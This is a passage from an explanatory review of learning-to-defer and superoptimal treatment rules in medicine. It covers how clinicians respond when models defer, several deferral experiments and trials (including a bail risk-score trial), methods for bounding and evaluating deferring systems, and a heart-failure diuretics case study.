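The superoptimal rule is learned from what doctors did but applied to what they say they would do. A doctor who doubts that her answer will count may give it less thought. The informed expert is right about 80% of each kind of patient when she decides. If she were right about only 60% when merely asked, a system that copied her answers would average 0.9, which is worse than treating everyone. Deferral avoids this problem because the expert makes the decision herself.

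Observing people's behaviour can sometimes replace asking the expert. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) uses data on whether patients take their assigned treatment, which can partly reveal the hidden differences between them.

Experts may also answer strategically. If the contrary expert trusts his own judgment and learns that the system reverses his decisions, he can get his way by saying the opposite of what he wants. His patients then average 0.3 again. They also average 0.3 if he accepts that he was wrong and starts choosing as the informed expert does, because the system then reverses his good decisions. Treating everyone would have been much better in either case.

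If an expert knows the rule and cares only about which treatment her patient gets, she has no reason to mislead a system that follows her recommendation, and she cannot influence one that ignores it. With two treatments, she therefore has a reason to mislead the system only when it does the opposite of what she recommends. This is also the only case in which the superoptimal rule beats the best deferral policy, so the rule's extra gain over deferral depends on the expert either not knowing about the reversal or not reacting to it.

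Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) note in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* that learning to defer also assumes an expert who does not learn. Stensrud and colleagues point out that changes in how doctors choose affect the optimal covariate-based rule less, because that rule depends on how patients respond to treatment. They suggest asking doctors what treatment they would have intended to give before they heard the study's results, though doctors may find that hard to reconstruct.

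The problem grows when the same doctor makes a series of decisions. In *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026) argue that people have little reason to state, or even think about, intentions they cannot carry out, and that repeated overruling may make their answers less reliable. They propose leaving the doctor in charge at first and letting an algorithm take over at the best moment for each patient. Until then, her actions show her intentions. At the handover, the algorithm uses her current intention and everything she did earlier, and afterwards she no longer needs to state her intentions.

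The best such rule does at least as well as either the doctor or the usual algorithm alone, because the handover can happen immediately or never. Laurendeau and colleagues illustrate it with a trial of 630 people with chronic back pain, who were randomized to a drug or self-care and, three months later, to exercise or psychological therapy. The trial did not record what physicians would have recommended, so the analysis combines it with a hypothetical set of 1,000 ordinary patient records.

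Stensrud and colleagues also describe a way to use the superoptimal rule without asking for the doctor's intention. The system shows her two recommendations, one for if she intends to treat the patient and one for if she intends not to. If each recommendation matches the corresponding intention, she knows that the data support her judgment about such patients. If the system recommends treatment in both cases, a doctor who was about to withhold it has a reason to reconsider. Because the doctor makes the final decision, the mathematical guarantee no longer applies. Researchers would have to record her intentions before and after she sees the recommendations to find out whether they improve her decisions.

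## What happens when the system is put into use

Methods that account for the expert's results take them from her old charts. In the running example, the hospital expects 1.2 per deferred patient because the informed expert's patients averaged 1.2 when she decided every case. Once a model is in use, she works under different conditions, so that average may no longer hold.

The simplest change is that someone else takes the deferred cases. If the coin-flip expert covers her nights and holidays and gets more than 44% of the deferred patients, deferral becomes worse than treating everyone. More time per case could instead make her more accurate. If she chose correctly for 90% of patients instead of 80%, deferral would be worth 1.35, and a system trained on the old charts might defer to her too rarely.

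The mix of cases the expert sees changes too. A router that uses only recorded covariates doesn't change which patients she sees among those with the same x, so her past average outcome for them would still be right if she treated them as before. But Ghoummaid and Shalit warn that she may behave differently once the easy cases are gone. She may tire sooner or lose her sense of what an ordinary patient looks like.

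If she knows that the model defers when it can't tell which treatment is better, she may also take a deferral to mean that the choice hardly matters or that the patient is unusually difficult. Suppose this makes her prescribe the drug less often, so that she misses 40% of the patients who need it instead of 20%, while still treating 20% of the others. Her patients would then average 1.0, no better than if everyone were treated.

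### Experiments on the message "the model defers"

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested whether the message accompanying a deferral affects people's accuracy. The task was to judge whether a photograph from a motion-triggered camera in the Serengeti contained an animal. A model handled about 99% of the photographs and deferred on the rest. The researchers showed 198 paid online participants 80 deferred photographs, chosen so that the model was right about exactly half. Each photograph came with a statement that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, both or neither.

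Participants were right 61.9% of the time when told only that the model had deferred, and 58.4% of the time when they saw no message. The researchers suspect that the message made people expect a hard photograph and concentrate more. Seeing the model's prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average. When the model was wrong and participants saw only its prediction, they were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

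The experiment compares messages with each other, not people's work with and without a model. All the participants had practised with the model's help and knew that it sometimes deferred, so even their results on photographs without a message don't show how they would have done alone. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the same pattern would hold for other tasks or for people with more expertise.

A later experiment on clinicians did include a baseline without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, recruited 259 clinicians in nine American states to decide how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, based on descriptions of 45 real cases. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can cause the condition, alone or together, and each needs a different treatment. Every clinician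 decided three cases without AI and then six with it. For those six, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians saw all the model's predictions. The other half saw "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few of the right ones.

The table covers only the conditions for which the model's prediction was wrong or the system would have withheld it.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Model defers |
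|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Deferral prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. If the informed expert's rate of missed treatments rose by the same 11 percentage points, her average would fall from 1.2 to 1.09, and she would lose more than half her advantage over treating everyone.

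Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it was not such a sign. Clinicians may also have thought more readily of the conditions with visible predictions. The second explanation would not apply to a system that hands over the whole decision, as the treatment methods do. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by only 2 points among those who had, so the effect might fade with practice. But the experienced group also included more physicians and more older people. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue may also account for part of the difference.

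Announcing a deferral improved accuracy in one experiment and increased a dangerous kind of error in the other. A hospital therefore has to measure how its own doctors respond to the announcement, because it can't correct an expert's old average by a standard amount.

### A randomized trial of risk scores for judges

Courts have tested algorithmic advice on real decisions. Earlier studies of risk scores, including one by Stevenson and Doleac (2022), were observational and relied on score thresholds or the gradual introduction of the scores. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) instead analysed a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, for which Imai and colleagues had published a first analysis in 2023. In randomly selected cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a set of scores based on age and criminal history, and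 a recommendation on whether to require cash bail.

The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases with the scores and 69.9% without them. But the judge required cash bail about equally often, in 25.6% of cases with the scores and 25.2% without them.

To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers considered two kinds of error: releasing someone who then missed court or committed a crime, and requiring bail from someone who would have done neither. They couldn't count errors of the second kind from the records, but they could use the trial to estimate how the number changed. Suppose that in 100 cases, a judge without the scores releases 60 people who stay out of trouble and 15 who don't. In another 100 cases, with the scores, the judge releases 62 and 14. Because of random assignment, both groups should contain the same number of people who would stay out of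 trouble if released. The judge released two more of them with the scores, so two fewer faced unnecessary bail. There was also one fewer mistaken release, making three fewer errors per 100 cases. The calculation assumes that the scores affect people's behaviour only through the judge's decision.

In the trial, the scores did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how the recommendations would have done without a judge. They could estimate only a range, because nobody knows how the people the judge did not release would have behaved if the algorithm had released them. The range was narrow enough to show that the recommendations alone would have made more errors than the judge about missed court dates and new violent crime. The recommendations tended to require bail too often.

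This was a trial of advice, since the judge decided every case. The same design would work for deferral if a hospital randomly chose when to switch its system on. The analysis would be simpler, because every patient has a recorded outcome and the hospital could compare average outcomes with the system on and off. The difference would include the effect of any change in how the doctors behave.

### Bounding the difference before launch

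Before running such a trial, a hospital would want some idea of the likely result. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) uses past records to bound the difference in performance between a proposed policy and the existing one. These records show outcomes only for people the existing policy selected, such as patients whom doctors enrolled in a care programme.

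Suppose the old and new policies would both enrol the same 30 of 100 patients and both turn away the same 50. Only the old policy would enrol another ten, six of whom turn out to need the programme. Only the new policy would enrol the last ten, and nobody knows how many of them need it. The needs of the 50 patients whom both policies turn away are also unknown, so each policy makes 60 decisions that can't be checked. An analyst who bounds the number of correct decisions separately for each policy and then subtracts would find that the new policy makes between 62 fewer and 58 more correct decisions than the old one.

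But the policies treat 50 of those patients identically, so those patients can't make one policy better than the other. Only the ten whom the new policy would add are in doubt, and the new policy would make between 12 fewer and 8 more correct decisions than the other. Guerdan and colleagues compute this narrower range directly. An analyst can narrow it further with an instrumental variable or a limit on hidden confounding, such as Λ.

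One study applied the method to about 48,000 records from a programme for high-risk patients, in which doctors decided whom to enrol with the help of an algorithm. The proposed policy used the algorithm alone. Under the marginal sensitivity model, the bounds on the difference between the two policies showed that a smaller share of the patients turned away would truly be low-risk under the proposed policy. This held in every subgroup except white patients under 65. Bounding each policy separately gave a clear answer only for patients aged 65 and over. The records were a synthetic version of the originals, so the result is more an illustration of the method than an evaluation of the programme.

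Deferral should make it easier to compare the old and new policies if the expert decides deferred cases as she did before, because the policies then differ only on cases the model decides. If she decides differently, the deferred cases can also contribute to the difference between the policies, and a range based on the old records can miss the true difference however many records there are.

### What a running system's own records can show

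After launch, the system produces new records that reflect the expert's current behaviour. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) explains what analysts can learn from these records about predictive accuracy. If the system stores the model's answer even when it defers, an analyst can compare the model's accuracy with the human's on the deferred cases. The average difference is the effect of deferral on those cases.

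In a test on hateful posts, human answers raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points on the 10% of posts that the system deferred. The gain can differ between groups. When a system for reading chest X-rays deferred 20% of cases, accuracy on those cases rose by 26 percentage points for men, but the gain for women was smaller and not statistically significant.

This comparison requires the correct answer for every case, which treatment records don't contain.

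A second approach, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, doesn't need stored answers. Most deferring systems give each case a score and defer if it exceeds a threshold. Cases just above and just below the threshold should be nearly alike, so a jump in accuracy there measures the effect of asking the human about such cases. This assumes that the model's accuracy and the human's accuracy both change smoothly with the score around the threshold.

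The direction of the jump also shows how to adjust the threshold. In a synthetic test, the model and human together did best when the model kept 40% to 50% of cases. When it kept only 20%, asking the human lowered accuracy at the threshold by 36 percentage points, which suggests the system was deferring too much. When it kept 60%, asking the human raised accuracy at the threshold by 49 points. On the real datasets, most of the estimates were not statistically significant, partly because the test sets were small.

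A hospital could use the same design with patient outcomes in place of accuracy. For the rule based on CATE intervals, the score could be the distance between the interval and zero. The result would apply only to patients near the threshold. The hospital with two wards would have no such patients, because everyone in a ward has the same score. The design also compares the model with the expert as she now works. If the system has made her decisions worse, the hospital would learn that deferral helps less than expected, but not that patients were better off before the system arrived.

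### Deferring now or one step later

Chronic illnesses require a series of decisions, and each one affects the patient's later condition. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, start with a fixed model that a hospital wants to use, and with records of what its own experts did. At each step, their method defers if

P( value if the model acts now < value if the expert acts now − c ) > τ

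Here c is the cost of asking and τ is a threshold that the hospital chooses. The comparison is between asking now and waiting at least one more step, because the value of each includes everything that happens later, when the system will again sometimes act and sometimes defer. The algorithm starts with the last step and works backwards, so the later deferrals are already settled when it reaches an earlier step. To find the probability, it draws many possible versions of how patients' conditions change, all consistent with the records, and counts how often asking now is better.

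Looking ahead matters when a bad decision takes time to do harm. In a synthetic test with 15 steps, one state is worth −5 points and every other state is worth 1. The fixed model makes poor choices in three earlier states that still look harmless. The new method asks the expert before the patient reaches the bad state, while a method that considers only the next reward waits until the patient is already there.

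The table shows the average total reward in this test and three others, with the share of decisions deferred in brackets.

| Test | Model alone | Expert alone | Deferral based on the next reward | Deferral based on all later rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | −1.8 | 5.5 | 5.6 (100%) | 8.0 (51%) |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.8 (41%) | 36.9 (40%) |
| HIV, switch to second-line drugs | 5.8 | 14.1 | 9.7 (53%) | 14.8 (34%) |
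| HIV, different viral subtype | 3.3 | 5.6 | 4.6 (34%) | 8.8 (46%) |

In the diabetes simulator, looking ahead made almost no difference because the effects of insulin appear quickly. In the first HIV test, the new method's advantage over the expert was within the margin of error, although the method deferred to the expert on only about a third of decisions.

None of the tests involved a person responding to a deferral. The diabetes expert was another algorithm, and the HIV experts were treatment protocols that Joshi and colleagues applied to records of 32,960 patients. The method also assumes that the expert chooses based on the patient's recorded state, so it does not allow for a hidden confounder.

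Adding a second decision would be difficult. With a single decision, the expert's charts directly give the value of deferring. Suppose the informed expert's patients come in twice, with the same possible outcomes at each visit. If she decides both times, her charts show a total of 2.4. If she decides at the first visit and the model treats everyone at the second, the total depends on outcomes that the charts don't contain. So the charts give the value of deferring at the first visit only if the system also defers at the second.

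### Diuretics for patients with heart and kidney failure

In *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025), Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, including CARED co-developer Uri Shalit, describe a procedure for turning hospital records into treatment recommendations, with the option to defer. They applied it to patients hospitalized with acute heart failure who then developed a kidney injury. Diuretics relieve the congestion that heart failure causes but can deprive the kidneys of blood, and no clear guidelines exist. The model chose between reducing the dose and keeping or raising it. The outcome was how far creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, returned to its admission level within a week, with 100% meaning a full return.

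The data came from 2,157 hospital stays at one university medical centre between 2004 and 2015. To look for hidden confounders, the researchers spent months talking to the doctors and watching them work. Every factor the doctors mentioned was in the hospital's records, and the analysis included about 200 covariates. The researchers also modelled the propensity score and asked clinicians whether its most influential covariates made sense. The system deferred a patient when similar patients nearly always received the same treatment, leaving 461 of the 530 test cases.

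These checks can miss cues that a doctor acts on without noticing. To allow for them, the researchers used Jesson and colleagues' intervals, which led to another 139 deferrals. But they set Λ at only about 1.1. If a patient's chart implies a 50% chance of a treatment, this assumes that everything unrecorded could raise that chance to 52.5% at most. In the main results, the system leaves out even this allowance and defers only patients with extreme propensities.

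| Policy | Estimated return to baseline |
|---|---|
| Doctors' actual decisions | 22.1% |
| Keep or raise the dose for everyone | 13.4% |
| Reduce the dose for everyone | 37.6% |
| Best learned policy (ridge regression) | 45.8% |
| Second-best learned policy (boosted trees) | 40.9% |
| Worst learned policy (Bayesian trees) | 20.2% |

The two best policies beat the doctors in more than 98% of 10,000 resamples of the test data. Neither was significantly better than reducing the dose for everyone. But that simple rule looked worse for the heart than current practice, with more patients back in hospital within 30 days. Of the two policies, only the one based on boosted trees appeared to improve both outcomes. Some patients may have died within the 30 days, which would distort the comparison.

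The gain over the doctors is weaker evidence than it looks, because an analyst who assumes unconfoundedness will always find a rule that seems at least as good as the expert, apart from estimation error. If the doctors reduced the dose mainly for patients who already looked better at the bedside, reducing it would seem more effective than it is. The learned policies also varied widely, and their estimates of who benefits were only weakly correlated, which is a warning sign by the procedure's own standards.

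The estimates also assume that doctors would treat deferred patients as they always have, although Gutman and colleagues acknowledge that the system could change how doctors work. They describe a clinical trial as the ultimate test. Before a trial can start, the software must be able to read hospital records in real time, and the researchers want to define the treatments more precisely, since keeping a dose the same and raising it are different decisions.

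The other methods are no closer to clinical use. Gao and Yin tested ConfHAI, Ghoummaid and Shalit tested CARED, and Li and colleagues tested CTLD on simulated or historical data, not on new patients. Some deferring systems have gone further, but they classify cases and don't choose treatments. Palomba and colleagues mention one that scores sleep stages and a pilot that uses a language model to classify disorders.

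A trial of deferral can be run with several hundred patients. If the informed expert's hospital installed a system that treats everyone and switched it on for a random half of its patients, about 310 patients in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the loss of 0.2 per patient. Randomizing patient by patient would not fully test the effect on the doctors, because the same doctor would still see ordinary cases from the other half. Switching the system on for whole wards or weeks would be closer to normal use, but it would need more patients, since patients on the same ward or in the same week tend to have similar outcomes.
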